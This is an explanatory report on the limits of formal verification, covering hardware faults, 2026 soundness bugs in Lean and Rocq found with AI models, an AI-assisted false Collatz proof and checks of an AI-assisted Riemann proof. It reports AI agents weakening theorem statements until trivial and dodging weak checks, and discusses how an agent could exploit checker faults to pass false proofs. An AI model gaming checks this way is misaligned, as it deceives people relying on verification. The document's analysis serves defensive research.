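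Sometimes the description of an instruction is wrong even though the processor works properly. For speed, libcrux uses AVX2 instructions, which let Intel processors work on several numbers at once. Its proofs rely on axioms that describe what these instructions do, and the verifier accepts these axioms without proof. Symbolic Software (2026) found a mistake that made some of them false. A false axiom can support a proof that faulty code is correct. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found a comparable mistake in the official description of a RISC-V core. Developers can look for such errors by running each instruction on many inputs and checking whether a real processor's results match the description.

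The assumption about memory can fail even when the model matches the manual. Main memory stores each bit as an electric charge in closely packed rows of cells. The charge leaks, so the memory chip refreshes each row many times a second. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads certain rows so often between refreshes that it disturbs neighbouring rows and flips some of their bits. The program can therefore change data belonging to other software while reading only memory it is allowed to read.

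Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Intel documented the effect in 2014, producing errors in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested. The following year, Google researchers used it to change the tables in which an operating system records which memory each program may use. This let a program without special permissions access all of the computer's memory.

A proof of the operating system's code doesn't rule out a Rowhammer attack. In the xv6 model, for example, memory is a log of writes, and a value can change only when the log gets a new entry. Rowhammer changes the value without a new entry. The theorem that no user program can corrupt the kernel's memory is still true of the model, but the computer no longer behaves like the model.

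A more cautious model could allow some memory errors. Error-correcting memory, for instance, stores extra bits so that it can repair a single flipped bit in each small group. A proof could allow one error per group and show that the system still works. It would still have to assume that no group ever has more errors than the memory can correct. That is a weaker assumption than error-free memory, but it can fail, because researchers have flipped several bits in the same group.

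Many models also leave out timing, which can leak an encryption program's key. Cryptographers try to write code that takes the same time for every key, but Bhargavan warns that a compiler can undo this by adding steps that depend on secret data. Cryspen gives no formal guarantee against such leaks in the compiled program. Checking the compiled instructions would reveal many of the added steps, but developers would still have to assume that the processor takes the same time to run an instruction whatever numbers it works on.

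The last assumption, that the computer loads the right program, depends partly on firmware, the software built into hardware. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers used Claude to find a flaw in the update process of Caliptra, a security component for chips. The flaw could let Caliptra run unverified firmware. A proof about a program does not protect against an attacker who can replace that program before it starts.

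## Faults in the proof checkers themselves

The theorem about lean-zip remained true even though the program crashed, because Lean's kernel had checked the proof correctly. A soundness bug in the kernel would remove that assurance. During 2026, people working with AI models found such bugs in Rocq, Lean and several independent checkers for Lean.

### Why one proof of False is enough

Anything follows from a contradiction. Suppose a checker accepts a proof of some statement P and also a proof that P is false. For any other statement Q, the argument runs:

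1. P is true, so "P or Q" is true.
2. P is false, so the true half of "P or Q" must be Q.

Lean and Rocq both have a statement named False, which should have no proof, and a rule that derives any statement from it. People who look for soundness bugs therefore try to prove False. If they succeed, a dishonest author can get the checker to accept any statement, such as Fermat's Last Theorem or the claim that a sandbox never opens a forbidden connection. Other people's existing proofs are probably still fine, because honest authors have no reason to use the strange constructions that an exploit needs.

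Designers keep the kernel small so that experts can examine it closely enough to find such bugs. But even a perfect kernel would be useless if the logic it implements were contradictory. In 1901 Bertrand Russell discovered a contradiction in the set theory of his day, which allowed a set of all sets that don't contain themselves. As Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, set theorists responded by adopting axioms that rule out such sets, while Russell developed type theory, in which trying to write one down is a syntax error. Lean uses a form of type theory. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino cite work by Werner and Carneiro showing that Lean's logic is free of contradiction exactly if standard set theory remains so when one adds the assumption that infinitely many extremely large sets exist. Set theorists have worked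 with such assumptions for decades without finding a contradiction. The kernel faults of 2026 came from programming mistakes, not from the logic.

### From Rocq in March to Lean's kernel in July

In March 2026, a researcher named Stérin used Claude Opus 4.6 to look for soundness bugs. The search produced seven proofs of False in Rocq and three in two unofficial checkers for Lean, but none in Lean's official kernel. By late August, people using newer models had found several faults in the official kernel. Unless all of these were introduced after March, Stérin's search missed at least one.

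Patrick Hulin found one of them in July with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The kernel should reject any declaration that contains a loose variable, one that nothing in the declaration defines. It checked definitions and theorems for this but not "opaque" declarations, whose contents are hidden from later proofs. A malicious file could use the gap to prove False. Lean (2026) fixed the fault in version 4.32.1 on 22 July and noted that an attacker gained little from it. The malicious file had to run its own code in the same process as the kernel, and a file that can do that already has more direct ways to fake a result.

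Lean's developers recommend a tool called comparator for checking proofs from an untrusted author. This fault did not affect it. The reader supplies a "challenge", a file that states the theorem and leaves the proof blank. Comparator checks that the author's files prove exactly that theorem and use only permitted axioms. It then passes an exported copy of the proof to the kernel and, optionally, to other checkers. The exported copy is plain data, so it can't run code that tampers with the kernel or the other checkers.

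### The "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture

On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, produced with AI assistance, that the Collatz conjecture is false. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, the sequence is 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The proof had no "sorry" in it, and it was accepted by both Lean's kernel and a recent version of nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in the programming language Rust. The proof was wrong, and the checkers accepted it because of two different faults.

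The fault in Lean's kernel concerned inductive types, which are kinds of data defined by the ways of building them. A list of numbers, for example, is either empty or a number followed by another list. In a nested inductive type, the type being defined appears inside another type. For example, a family tree can be defined as a person with a list of smaller family trees. To process such a type, the kernel first builds an auxiliary type without the nesting, here a special-purpose "list of family trees".

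Some types also have a phantom parameter, a piece of information that none of their data uses. For example, a list of weights might have the label "kilograms" attached although every entry is a plain number. The kernel dropped phantom parameters when it built the auxiliary type, and never checked what the author had put there. It could therefore accept a meaningless expression, which could lead to a proof of False. Lean's ordinary front end, which processes what users type, would have caught the expression, but an attacker can bypass it by sending the declaration straight to the kernel.

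De Moura's account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, explains how the same proof got past nanoda. Unlike Lean's kernel, nanoda checked the expression that Kumar's proof hid in the phantom position, but wrongly accepted it because of an unrelated fault in how it handled projections. A projection takes one part out of a larger object, such as the first number out of a pair. It also names the object's type, and nanoda did not check that name.

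On 28 July, Gopinathan, who had also tested lean-zip, reduced the proof to a short proof of False and reported it. Lean's developers had a fix within an hour and released it the same day in version 4.32.2. In the release note, they warned that an attacker could exploit this fault even against someone who used comparator. They also urged people who check potentially malicious proofs to update nanoda, in which Jeremy Chen had reported a separate fault shortly before.

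Given the timing, the AI model could have read about the nanoda fault and designed the proof around it. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model did this. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested that both faults were discovered in the same month because models strong enough to find them had just become available. The evidence doesn't show which explanation is correct.

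### Further faults in August

Lean's developers then searched the kernel for similar mistakes. Version 4.33.0, released on 10 August, fixed five soundness bugs, including the two from July. According to the developers, two of the five also affected people who relied on comparator without an additional checker such as nanoda.

Version 4.33.1 followed on 21 August with more repairs. According to Lean, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used the company's internal models to find a fault in how the kernel recorded which expressions were equal. If it had confirmed that *a* equals *b* and that *b* equals *c*, it grouped all three and would then confirm that *a* equals *c*. That reasoning is sound, but if the kernel checked *a* against *c* first, it could miss the connection and reject the equality, so the result depended on the order of the checks. A carefully built file could exploit this to make the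 kernel construct a rule whose behaviour did not match its type, and then derive False. An OpenAI agent wrote two such exploits, and nanoda rejected both.

Another fault let people extract data from a proof in some cases. Lean must prevent this because it treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal. Suppose one proof that "some even number exists" uses 2 and another uses 4. If someone could extract those numbers, the equality of the two proofs would imply that 2 = 4. The kernel's guard against this applied only to objects it had identified as proofs. In some unusual cases, the kernel couldn't simplify an object's type far enough to tell whether it was a proof. It then treated the object as if it weren't one instead of rejecting the file, so the guard didn't apply. Checking with nanoda didn't reveal the fault, because nanoda accepted the same false proof. The repair took two attempts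 because another part of the kernel contained a copy of the faulty test.

Two more problems were in software that the kernel depends on. One was in Lean's runtime, as was the overflow that malicious ZIP files could trigger. The runtime used a 32-bit counter to count the references to an object, and an attacker could make the counter wrap around on a computer with at least 18 GB of free memory. The runtime might then release memory that the kernel was still using, which could lead to a proof of False. The other problem was in GMP, a widely used library for arithmetic with very large numbers, whose older versions give wrong results in rare cases. The runtime and GMP are much harder to review than the kernel, and anyone who relies only on the official kernel has to trust all three.

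### A short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem

In September, the security company Trail of Bits reported a fault outside the kernel that also led to a contradiction. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes how staff came across the fault while testing GPT-5.6 as a code reviewer.

The fault was in a low-level function that extracts part of a text string. If a program requests one byte from a position extremely far past the end of the string, the function should return an empty string, and by its logical definition it does. The compiled version returned the whole original string instead. One calculation inside Lean could therefore prove that the result was empty, while another that ran the compiled code could prove that it wasn't. Trail of Bits used this contradiction to derive Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines.

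Lean's kernel does not normally accept the output of compiled code as evidence. A user who wants a fast answer to a long calculation can use the native_decide command, which adds an axiom stating that the compiled program gave the right result. In this case that axiom was false, although the kernel checked the short proof correctly. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, and here the list included one axiom besides the three standard ones. A reader who permits only those three would have rejected the proof, but the fault did matter to people who had deliberately chosen to trust the compiler.

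Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory-safety part of the problem about three hours after the report, and the remaining mismatch took five days to fix.

### Can AI output compromise soundness?

In May 2026, before the summer's discoveries, Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach described a way to verify cryptographic programs written in Rust (*A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*). Tools translate the program into Lean, and AI systems help write the proofs. They write that "AI output cannot compromise soundness" because Lean's kernel checks every proof.

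The Collatz proof, which an AI system helped to write, is a counterexample because the kernel accepted it even though it was unsound. A safer claim would be that AI output can compromise soundness only through a fault in the checker or in something the checker depends on. There is no sign that this happened in the work of Klaus and colleagues. The two theorems they discuss in detail set upper limits on the result of a short function, and the AI system proved them by splitting the function into cases that a person can follow. An exploit would have stood out in proofs that short.

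In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless explicitly asked to. Agents have taken easier shortcuts, though. Paraskevopoulou's agent weakened a statement until it was trivial, and Philipp's tried to get around weak checks. Breaking a kernel is much harder than either, but events in the summer of 2026 suggest that the strongest models could do it.

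Lean's developers don't claim that the kernel is perfect. They repair faults quickly and recommend checking important proofs with several programs. They also run the Lean Kernel Arena, a public collection of checkers and test files, which according to Breitner had 36 checkers by December. They add known exploits to it as permanent tests. One of these, *Test "nat-rec-rules"*, targets checkers that don't properly verify a proof file's rules for calculating with whole numbers. A checker should derive the correct rules independently and compare them with the file's rules, but a faulty checker might compare the file's rules with themselves, which always succeeds. The test file uses a false rule to prove False, so a sound checker has to reject it.

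After a fix, a computer can also recheck every old proof without human effort, which nobody can do with thirty years of peer review. But repair begins only when someone reports the fault, and a person or an AI agent that wants to pass off false proofs has a reason to keep quiet. Users must also install the new version. At the time of the Collatz proof, a repaired version of nanoda already existed, but the week-old copy still failed.

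Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a comment on the Collatz affair, notes that people have found soundness bugs in many proof assistants besides Lean, including Isabelle, and that another could turn up at any time.

### What a second checker adds

The case for several checkers depends on how likely they are to fail together. Suppose that each of two checkers wrongly accepts a false proof with chance *p*. The chance that both accept it is

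P(both accept) = *p* × *r*,

where *r* is the chance that the second checker accepts a false proof that has already fooled the first. If the faults are independent, having fooled one checker doesn't help a proof with the other, so *r* = *p* and the result is *p*<sup>2</sup>. With an invented value of 1 in 1,000 for *p*, the chance falls to 1 in a million.

That improvement shrinks quickly if the checkers share faults. If the second checker accepts a tenth of the false proofs that fool the first, the chance of a joint failure is 1 in 10,000, a hundred times higher. If they share all their faults, *r* = 1 and the second checker adds nothing.

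An article on the new reliance on machine checking, Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, states that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be in another. The record from July and August is mixed:

| Fault in Lean's kernel | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked phantom parameters | Did not share the fault | Shared it |
| Equality depends on the order of questions | Rejected both exploits | Not reported |
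| Guard between proofs and data fails | Accepted the same false proof | Probably not affected |
| Counter in Lean's runtime wraps round | Not affected | Not reported |

The checker lean4lean, by Mario Carneiro, had the same fault with phantom parameters as the official kernel because its treatment of inductive types is translated from that kernel's. Copying is common among the 36 checkers in the arena. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* describes an experimental variant of nanoda that skips some comparisons to save time. It rejects all 49 of the false proofs in the arena's tests, but a mistake in the code it inherited from nanoda would appear in both. The 36 checkers therefore provide fewer than 36 independent checks. Even people who write a checker from scratch may misread the same difficult passage of a shared description, which could explain why nanoda accepted the false proof about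 data.

The calculation also assumes that the false proof arose by chance. An author who knows of one fault in each checker can try to write a single proof that exploits both. If that works, the chance of a joint failure is 1, however small *p* was for ordinary mistakes. The faults can be unrelated, as they were with the Collatz proof, which both checkers accepted because it exploited a fault in each.

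Even without that knowledge, an AI agent can keep trying. If each of a million different false proofs has an independent one-in-a-million chance of passing both checkers, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)<sup>1,000,000</sup> ≈ 63%.

A second checker protects very well against honest mistakes but much less well against an author who is looking for faults to exploit. It is still worth having, because an attacker then needs a fault in each checker that the same proof can exploit, and nanoda stopped both of the OpenAI agent's exploits.

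A better defence would be a checker with a proof that it never accepts a false statement. Carneiro has been working towards one with lean4lean for years. Breitner began looking for a quicker route at the end of July, with Claude doing much of the programming. He first tried to make a version of nanoda that justified each step in set theory as it ran, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow. By November he had a verified checker called con-leche. Its guarantee assumes that set theory is consistent, and because con-leche is a Lean program, it still depends on Lean's compiler and runtime. However, if con-leche had contained the kinds of mistake that let false proofs through in July and August, the proof about it would have failed.

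### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis that nobody has read

The new checkers soon had an important job. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, whose zeros, the inputs at which it equals zero, are closely connected with how the prime numbers are distributed. The hypothesis is that

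if ζ(*s*) = 0 and *s* is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of *s* is ½.

Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean but no ordinary proof. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that a machine-written draft ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he considered unreadable. He admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out and that his summary of them "might make zero sense".

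A day later, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the communities around Lean and Mathlib, its main mathematical library, declared full confidence in the result. They used four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published the week before in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026): whether the formal statement is the right one, whether the files compile, whether they prove that statement, and whether the proof is valid.

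The statement was unusually easy to check because Mathlib already contained a definition of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had examined and Alpöge had not written. Other results are harder to judge. A recent machine-checked classification of the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry, has about 5,600 lines of essential definitions by Buzzard's count, and he hasn't met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the most irregular groups.

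Compiling the files needs a powerful computer but no special knowledge. When Buzzard examined Anthropic's earlier 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory and the company had to lend him a larger one. For the Riemann proof, dozens of people compiled the files and obtained the same exported copy. Comparator and a similar function in con-leche both confirmed that the theorem proved was the one stated in Mathlib.

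*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) gives the most detailed record of the checks. All 175,187 files compiled without errors, and the theorem depended only on the three standard axioms. The axiom result mattered because the proof used Lean 4.33.1, which still had the string-slicing fault, and an exploit of that fault would have added a fourth axiom.

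| Checker | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's kernel, file by file | Accepted all 175,187 files | Not given |
| nanoda, on the exported proof | Accepted | 28 minutes with 80 parallel threads |
| con-leche, on the exported proof | Accepted | A little over 3 minutes with 64 threads |
| lean4lean, file by file | Accepted all, five of them only after a rerun with a higher step limit | Not given |

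An older version of con-leche returned no verdict because it did not support one of the types in the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities listed the official kernel among the programs that had checked the exported proof by 21 November, but a day later *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), a Russian news report, described the kernel's run as unfinished. This discrepancy matters little, since the same kernel had already accepted every file separately.

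Sutherland used Claude Code to run his checks, so one Anthropic product helped examine the work of another. He published the exported proof with digital fingerprints and instructions, and anyone with about 50 GB of memory can repeat the con-leche check in minutes. His use of Claude Code would be a serious weakness if people had to take his word for the results.

To get a false proof past all these checkers, as the Collatz proof got past two, Claude would have needed to exploit Lean's kernel, nanoda and lean4lean, all of which had been repaired since the summer, as well as a checker with its own proof of correctness. According to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*, Sutherland put the chance of something odd at approximately zero. That seems reasonable, and it compares well with the certainty human readers can offer. Twelve referees spent four years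 on the 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, and ended up "99% certain" that it was correct. Hales, who had co-written that proof, then led a project of about 20 person-years to have a computer check it.

People believed the proof of the Riemann hypothesis before it had gone through the reading and discussion that De Millo and colleagues thought belief depended on. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has circulated a draft that explains some of the methods, and Alpöge intends to work through the argument until he can write it up properly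 himself.

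## Whether language models can write the specifications

The people who checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis already had a formal statement of the hypothesis that experts had examined. Most programs have no formal statement of what they should do, so somebody has to write one. If people write every specification, a human mistake in one can still make a proof worthless, and if language models write them, somebody has to judge whether each one matches what people wanted.

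No proof checker can judge whether a specification matches what its author intended, because a checker works on formal statements and the intention may exist only in someone's head or in a paragraph of English. To compare the two mechanically, someone would first have to write the intention down formally, which would produce a second specification that might also fail to match the intention.

The intention may also be incomplete. Suppose a manager asks for a function that returns the longest name in a list. She may never have considered what should happen if two names tie or the list is empty. Until she decides, those cases have no right answer for a specification to match.

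### Four ways to get a specification wrong

A specification can be too weak, like the one for sorting that allowed an empty list. Qian, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation*, describe a Python task in which a function should return *x* if a flag is true and *y* if it is false. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote a specification that covered only the first case:

if the flag is true, then result = *x*.

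A function that always returns *x* satisfies this.

A specification can also contradict itself. In Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, one task is to return the first of the longest strings in a list. Claude 4.5 Opus tried to express "first" by requiring that no position of the result come after any position of a longest string. In the list ["a", "a"], the result "a" is at positions 0 and 1, so the specification requires 1 ≤ 0, which no program can satisfy.

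That mistake at least makes the proof fail. A contradiction in the conditions on the input is more dangerous. If a specification covers only numbers that are both above 10 and below 5, every program satisfies it, because there are no such numbers.

Another danger is that the model copies the code's behaviour into the specification. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a task about a shape that starts as one cell and grows at each step by adding every neighbouring cell. At step *n*, it has 2*n*(*n* − 1) + 1 cells. When GPT-5.5 saw only a correct program, it copied this formula into the specification, and the proof succeeded at once. If the programmer had typed *n* + 1 instead of *n* − 1, the copied specification would have required the wrong answer, and the proof would still have been valid.

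Finally, a model can prove a different statement from the one it started with. Paraskevopoulou's agent did this when it dropped a requirement from its compiler proof and made the rest trivial. To prevent this, Qian and colleagues keep the specification fixed while the model writes and repairs the code, so it can't delete a requirement or exclude awkward inputs to make the proof easier. This doesn't help if the specification was wrong from the start.

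### How models performed in three studies

The three studies gave models different information and measured success differently, so their scores are not directly comparable.

| | Yang and colleagues | Qian and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 164 short Python functions | 400 functions in C, Java, Rust and Python | 1,403 C programs from programming contests, 903 of them faulty |
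| What the model saw | A description and correct code | A description and the function's inputs and output type | A description and code that might be faulty |
| What counted as success | The specification allowed every correct answer tested, and no proof showed that it allowed a wrong one | The specification covered the whole requirement, and the model's code provably met it | For faulty code, the specification matched the requirement and verification failed |
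| Success rate, by model | 1–28% | 29–60% | 24–26% |

Yang and colleagues tested six models, all from 2025 or earlier, on writing specifications in Rocq. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 28%, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Opus about 15% each, and the other three less than 5%. Many specifications failed because Rocq could not compile them, including 22% of Gemini's and 92% of DeepSeek-V3.1's. Among the three best models, the most common cause of compilation errors was confusion between types, such as Rocq's two kinds of whole number.

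These scores reflect Gemini's ability to write proofs as much as the quality of the specifications. A specification passed only if Gemini wrote a separate proof for every correct answer in the tests, an average of 756 per task. Researchers with years of theorem-proving experience also wrote specifications for all 164 tasks, and theirs scored only 30% with the same prover. The best model therefore came close to the experts on this measure, but the measure probably rejected many good specifications from both.

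Qian and colleagues tested the whole process, in which a model read a description, wrote a specification, and then wrote code and tried to get it through a verifier. People had listed the individual requirements of each task, and an automatic solver scored the specification by testing whether it implied them. For conditions on the input, the solver instead tested whether the listed requirements implied the model's conditions, so a model got no credit for excluding valid inputs.

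Across four models, 71% of the programs passed verification, but only about 44% also had a specification that covered the whole requirement. So 38% of the verified programs had an incomplete specification by this measure. The true share may be lower, because the solver can miss a requirement that the model expressed in an unexpected form. The models succeeded on 63% of the Python tasks but only 17% of the C tasks, where a specification must also deal with memory addresses and state what the function leaves unchanged.

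Claude Sonnet 5 did best, with about 60%. When people supplied the specification, it produced verified code for 94% of the tasks, so it was much better at meeting a specification than at writing one. In *Agentic Model Checking* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), people also supplied the properties to prove, and a verifier using annotations from the paper's AI system completed the proofs for 209 of 251 C programs.

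Qian and colleagues then tried a more careful method, in which the model first lists the individual requirements, translates them into a specification and reviews it for omissions. The model later uses the verifier's error messages to repair the code. This raised the overall success rate to 49%, and Claude Sonnet 5's to 65.5%.

But more complete specifications can be harder to satisfy. When Kimi-K2.7-Code used the careful specification method without the repairs, its average coverage of the requirements in Rust rose from 70% to 76%, but the number of verified programs fell from 91 to 60 out of 100. Rewarding an agent for the number of programs it verifies may therefore also reward it for leaving out requirements.

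### When the code may be wrong

Wang and colleagues studied verification when it matters most, which is when nobody knows whether the code is right. They asked three models to write specifications for programs that people had submitted to programming contests, without telling the models which programs were faulty. They then used the verifier Frama-C to try to prove that each program met its specification. If the specification correctly describes the task, a correct program should pass and a faulty one should fail.

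When the program was correct, showing the models the task description made a proof less likely. The verifier completed 22.7% of the proofs when the models had seen only the code and 18.5% when they had also seen the description. In the growing-shape task, for example, the description led GPT-5.5 to define the number of cells step by step, as the task does. This specification was closer to the intention, but the verifier could not prove that it gives the formula in the code.

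Each model wrote a faithful specification for only about a quarter of the faulty programs. Verification failed for far more of them, but often because the specification itself was wrong or too complicated to classify. GPT-5.5's true share of faithful specifications may be higher, because people who examined 50 of them judged 15 to be faithful, while the automatic classification identified only 7.

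GPT-5.5's specifications accepted 33 of the 903 faulty programs, DeepSeek-v4-pro's accepted 69, and GPT-5.4-mini's accepted 83. In 60% of these cases the model had based its specification on the faulty code, and in the rest the specification was too weak to expose the fault.

These numbers look small until one compares them with the number of correct programs that passed:

| Model | Correct programs that passed | Faulty programs that passed | Share of passing programs that were faulty |
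|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 126 of 500 | 33 of 903 | 21% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 78 of 500 | 69 of 903 | 47% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 73 of 500 | 83 of 903 | 53% |

With GPT-5.4-mini's specifications, a program that passed verification was more likely to be faulty than correct. In ordinary use, a smaller share of the programs that passed would be faulty, because almost two-thirds of all the programs in this test were faulty. Wang and colleagues also turned off the models' extended reasoning, which may have lowered their scores.

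Wang and colleagues compared this with HoarePrompt, a method in which a model works through the code in ordinary English and then judges whether it is correct. On 557 of the programs, HoarePrompt with GPT-5.5 accepted 87.5% of the correct ones and 6.4% of the faulty ones, so about 12% of the programs it accepted were faulty. The model's judgment was a better guide than a proof here because the specifications were so unreliable, although a proof is normally much stronger evidence.

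Wang and colleagues had each model work out the requirement from the description alone, then revise its specification using the verifier's messages. This raised the success rate on faulty programs from 25% to 29%. But a failed proof doesn't show whether the code or the specification is at fault, so a model that assumes the specification is wrong may keep changing it until the faulty code passes.

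### What each check can miss

One way to check a specification is to run it on examples. It is wrong if it rules out an answer known to be correct, and too weak if it allows one known to be incorrect. Wang and colleagues tried up to 40 examples per specification and favoured examples on which the faulty program had given a wrong answer.

Examples can't reveal a mistake about a situation that none of them includes. The contradiction in the specification for the longest string, for instance, appears only when the same longest string occurs twice. The person who wrote the expected answers may also have misunderstood the task. Some specifications are also hard to run, and the automatic method could not classify 303 of the 727 syntactically valid specifications that GPT-5.5 wrote for faulty programs. Wang and colleagues attribute this to GPT-5.5's more complex definitions, so this check may become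 less useful as models write more complex specifications.

Another check uses deliberately broken programs. Yang and colleagues made changes to correct programs, such as replacing a plus with a minus or reversing a comparison, and also asked a model to introduce subtle bugs. They collected ten wrong answers per task and tested whether each specification allowed any of them. The seven-line change that exposed a gap in IronFleet's specification used the same idea.

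The check eliminated none of the specifications that had accepted all the correct answers. Yang and colleagues suggest that their many correct answers had already constrained the specifications. But correct answers can't expose a weak specification, since one that allows everything would accept them all. The models may have written few weak specifications for such small functions. The check could also have missed some, because a language model first judged whether a specification allowed the wrong answer and attempted a proof only if it judged that the specification did. Broken programs also test a specification only against the kinds of mistake that somebody thought to introduce.

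People can also compare specifications that were written independently. If a prover shows that two versions are equivalent, a slip in one of them is unlikely. For 29 of the tasks, Yang and colleagues had both a human and a model specification that had passed the earlier tests. The prover showed that 9 pairs were equivalent, proved only one direction of the equivalence for another 3, and proved neither direction for the other 17. The researchers read the 3 partly proved pairs and found that they were equivalent too, so a failed proof is weak evidence of a real difference.

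Agreement between two versions of a specification doesn't prove that they are right, because both authors may have misread the requirement in the same way. This is especially likely if one model wrote both. When the versions differ, the comparison doesn't show which is right.

Human reading is the only one of these checks that can compare the specification directly with what people want, but it is slow and fallible. Writing and cross-reviewing the 164 human specifications took several person-weeks, and Yang and colleagues still don't claim that the specifications are certainly correct. The requirement itself may also be unclear. The people who prepared Qian and colleagues' tasks sometimes had to settle details that the descriptions left open.

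The checks work best together because examples can reveal contradictions, broken programs can reveal omissions, and a second version can reveal an ambiguity that a person then has to resolve.

### Who might call the code

A specification must also define which inputs the code has to handle. This depends on the threat model, the assumptions about who might attack the program and what they control.

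Sun and colleagues use a function called read_u32 to illustrate the problem. They adapted it from VibeOS, an operating system written largely by AI. The function reads four bytes from a given address in memory and combines them into one number, without checking that four bytes are available there. In their example, a program that reads network packets checks the length of each packet before it calls read_u32, so none of its calls can read past the end of the packet, provided that the program receives the packet's true length.

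Sun and colleagues repeatedly find this pattern in AI-written code, where a function omits a safety check and every existing caller happens to make up for it. They distinguish active bugs, which an existing caller can trigger, from latent ones, which no existing caller can. A latent bug can still cause harm. For example, other software can call read_u32 with an address that has only two readable bytes, and the function will then read past the end.

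A developer could write either of these specifications:

- If four bytes are readable at the address, read_u32 reads only those bytes.
- Whatever address a caller supplies, read_u32 never reads memory it shouldn't.

The function meets the first specification and violates the second. A checker can confirm both facts but can't determine which specification the developer needs. If only the packet program can call the function, the first is enough. If other people's code can call it, the developer has to either document the condition and rely on callers to meet it, or change the function. An address in C doesn't include the length of the data, so the function would need the length as an extra input to check the condition itself.

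In Sun and colleagues' system, BMC-Agent, a language model proposes the conditions under which each function should be safe, and a bounded model checker looks for violations. The checker covers all inputs but follows the program for only a limited number of steps, so finding no violations is weaker than a full proof. When it finds one, the agent can report a bug or add a condition that excludes the input. An AI agent that writes specifications can easily make this decision without anyone noticing.

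Adding conditions can make any violation disappear. BMC-Agent therefore tests whether existing callers could supply the input that a new condition would exclude. In an analysis of 600 VibeOS functions, it rejected 95 proposed conditions over 611 rounds of revision. The test protects against hiding active bugs, but it covers only callers that the tool can see. If other people use the code as a library, the result holds for them only if they respect conditions that an AI inferred and they may never have read. Specifications made from fuzz tests have a similar limit, because an application may call a library in ways that the library's fuzz tests don't imitate.

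The threat model also affects what counts as a bug. BMC-Agent reported 43 possible bugs in VibeOS, and Sun and colleagues confirmed 21. They excluded reports that depended on extra assumptions about the environment or about how other code would use a function. In u-boot, a program that starts a computer, they confirmed 32 defects. An attacker can reach several of these only by supplying a removable disk or similar device, so they matter more for a machine in a public place than for a server in a locked room.

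BMC-Agent relies on a language model for part of this judgement too. The model assesses whether a failure could happen in the real system, and its answer also guides changes to the conditions. When Sun and colleagues removed this assessment in a test on 47 functions, the number of confirmed bugs fell from 11 to 1. The assessment was clearly useful, but it means the model helped determine which situations counted as realistic.

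### Whether specifications are easier to review than code

Much of the case for verification rests on specifications being easier to review than code. The seL4 specification is a third of the size of the C code, but a reviewer would still have to read thousands of lines.

For short functions, the specification can be longer than the program. One of Yang and colleagues' tasks is to sort the items at every third position of a list and leave the others where they are. A Python programmer can do this in two or three lines, but the specification takes 14 lines of Rocq. It has three conditions:

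- The output contains the same items as the input, each the same number of times.
- Items at the other positions stay the same.
- Items at every third position are in order.

The conditions are clear in English, but a reviewer has to notice if one is missing, which takes the same kind of attention as finding a bug in code. Without the first condition, for example, a function could replace every third item with zero and still satisfy the other two.

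Specifications can also contain code. The human authors used small recursive functions in about 40% of their specifications. The specifications became longer, harder to read and harder to prove things about when Yang and colleagues rewrote them without these functions. But a recursive function can have a bug like any other code, and a reviewer has to check it in much the same way.

None of the three studies of specification writing measured how quickly or accurately people review specifications compared with code. The case for specifications is therefore strongest where the specification is much shorter than the code, as it was for the library proofs, which shared a single requirement. A specification can also stay the same when programmers rewrite the code to make it faster, so people need to review it only once. They gain much less when the requirement consists of hundreds of special cases,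 as in a tax calculation, because the specification has to include them all.

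## Large-scale vulnerability finding with Claude Mythos and the shortage of people to act on it

A language model can search a program for bugs without a specification or a proof. It reads the code, looks for places where an attacker could make the program misbehave, and writes a report. This works on the old, unverified software that most computers run. People then have to check each report and repair the code.

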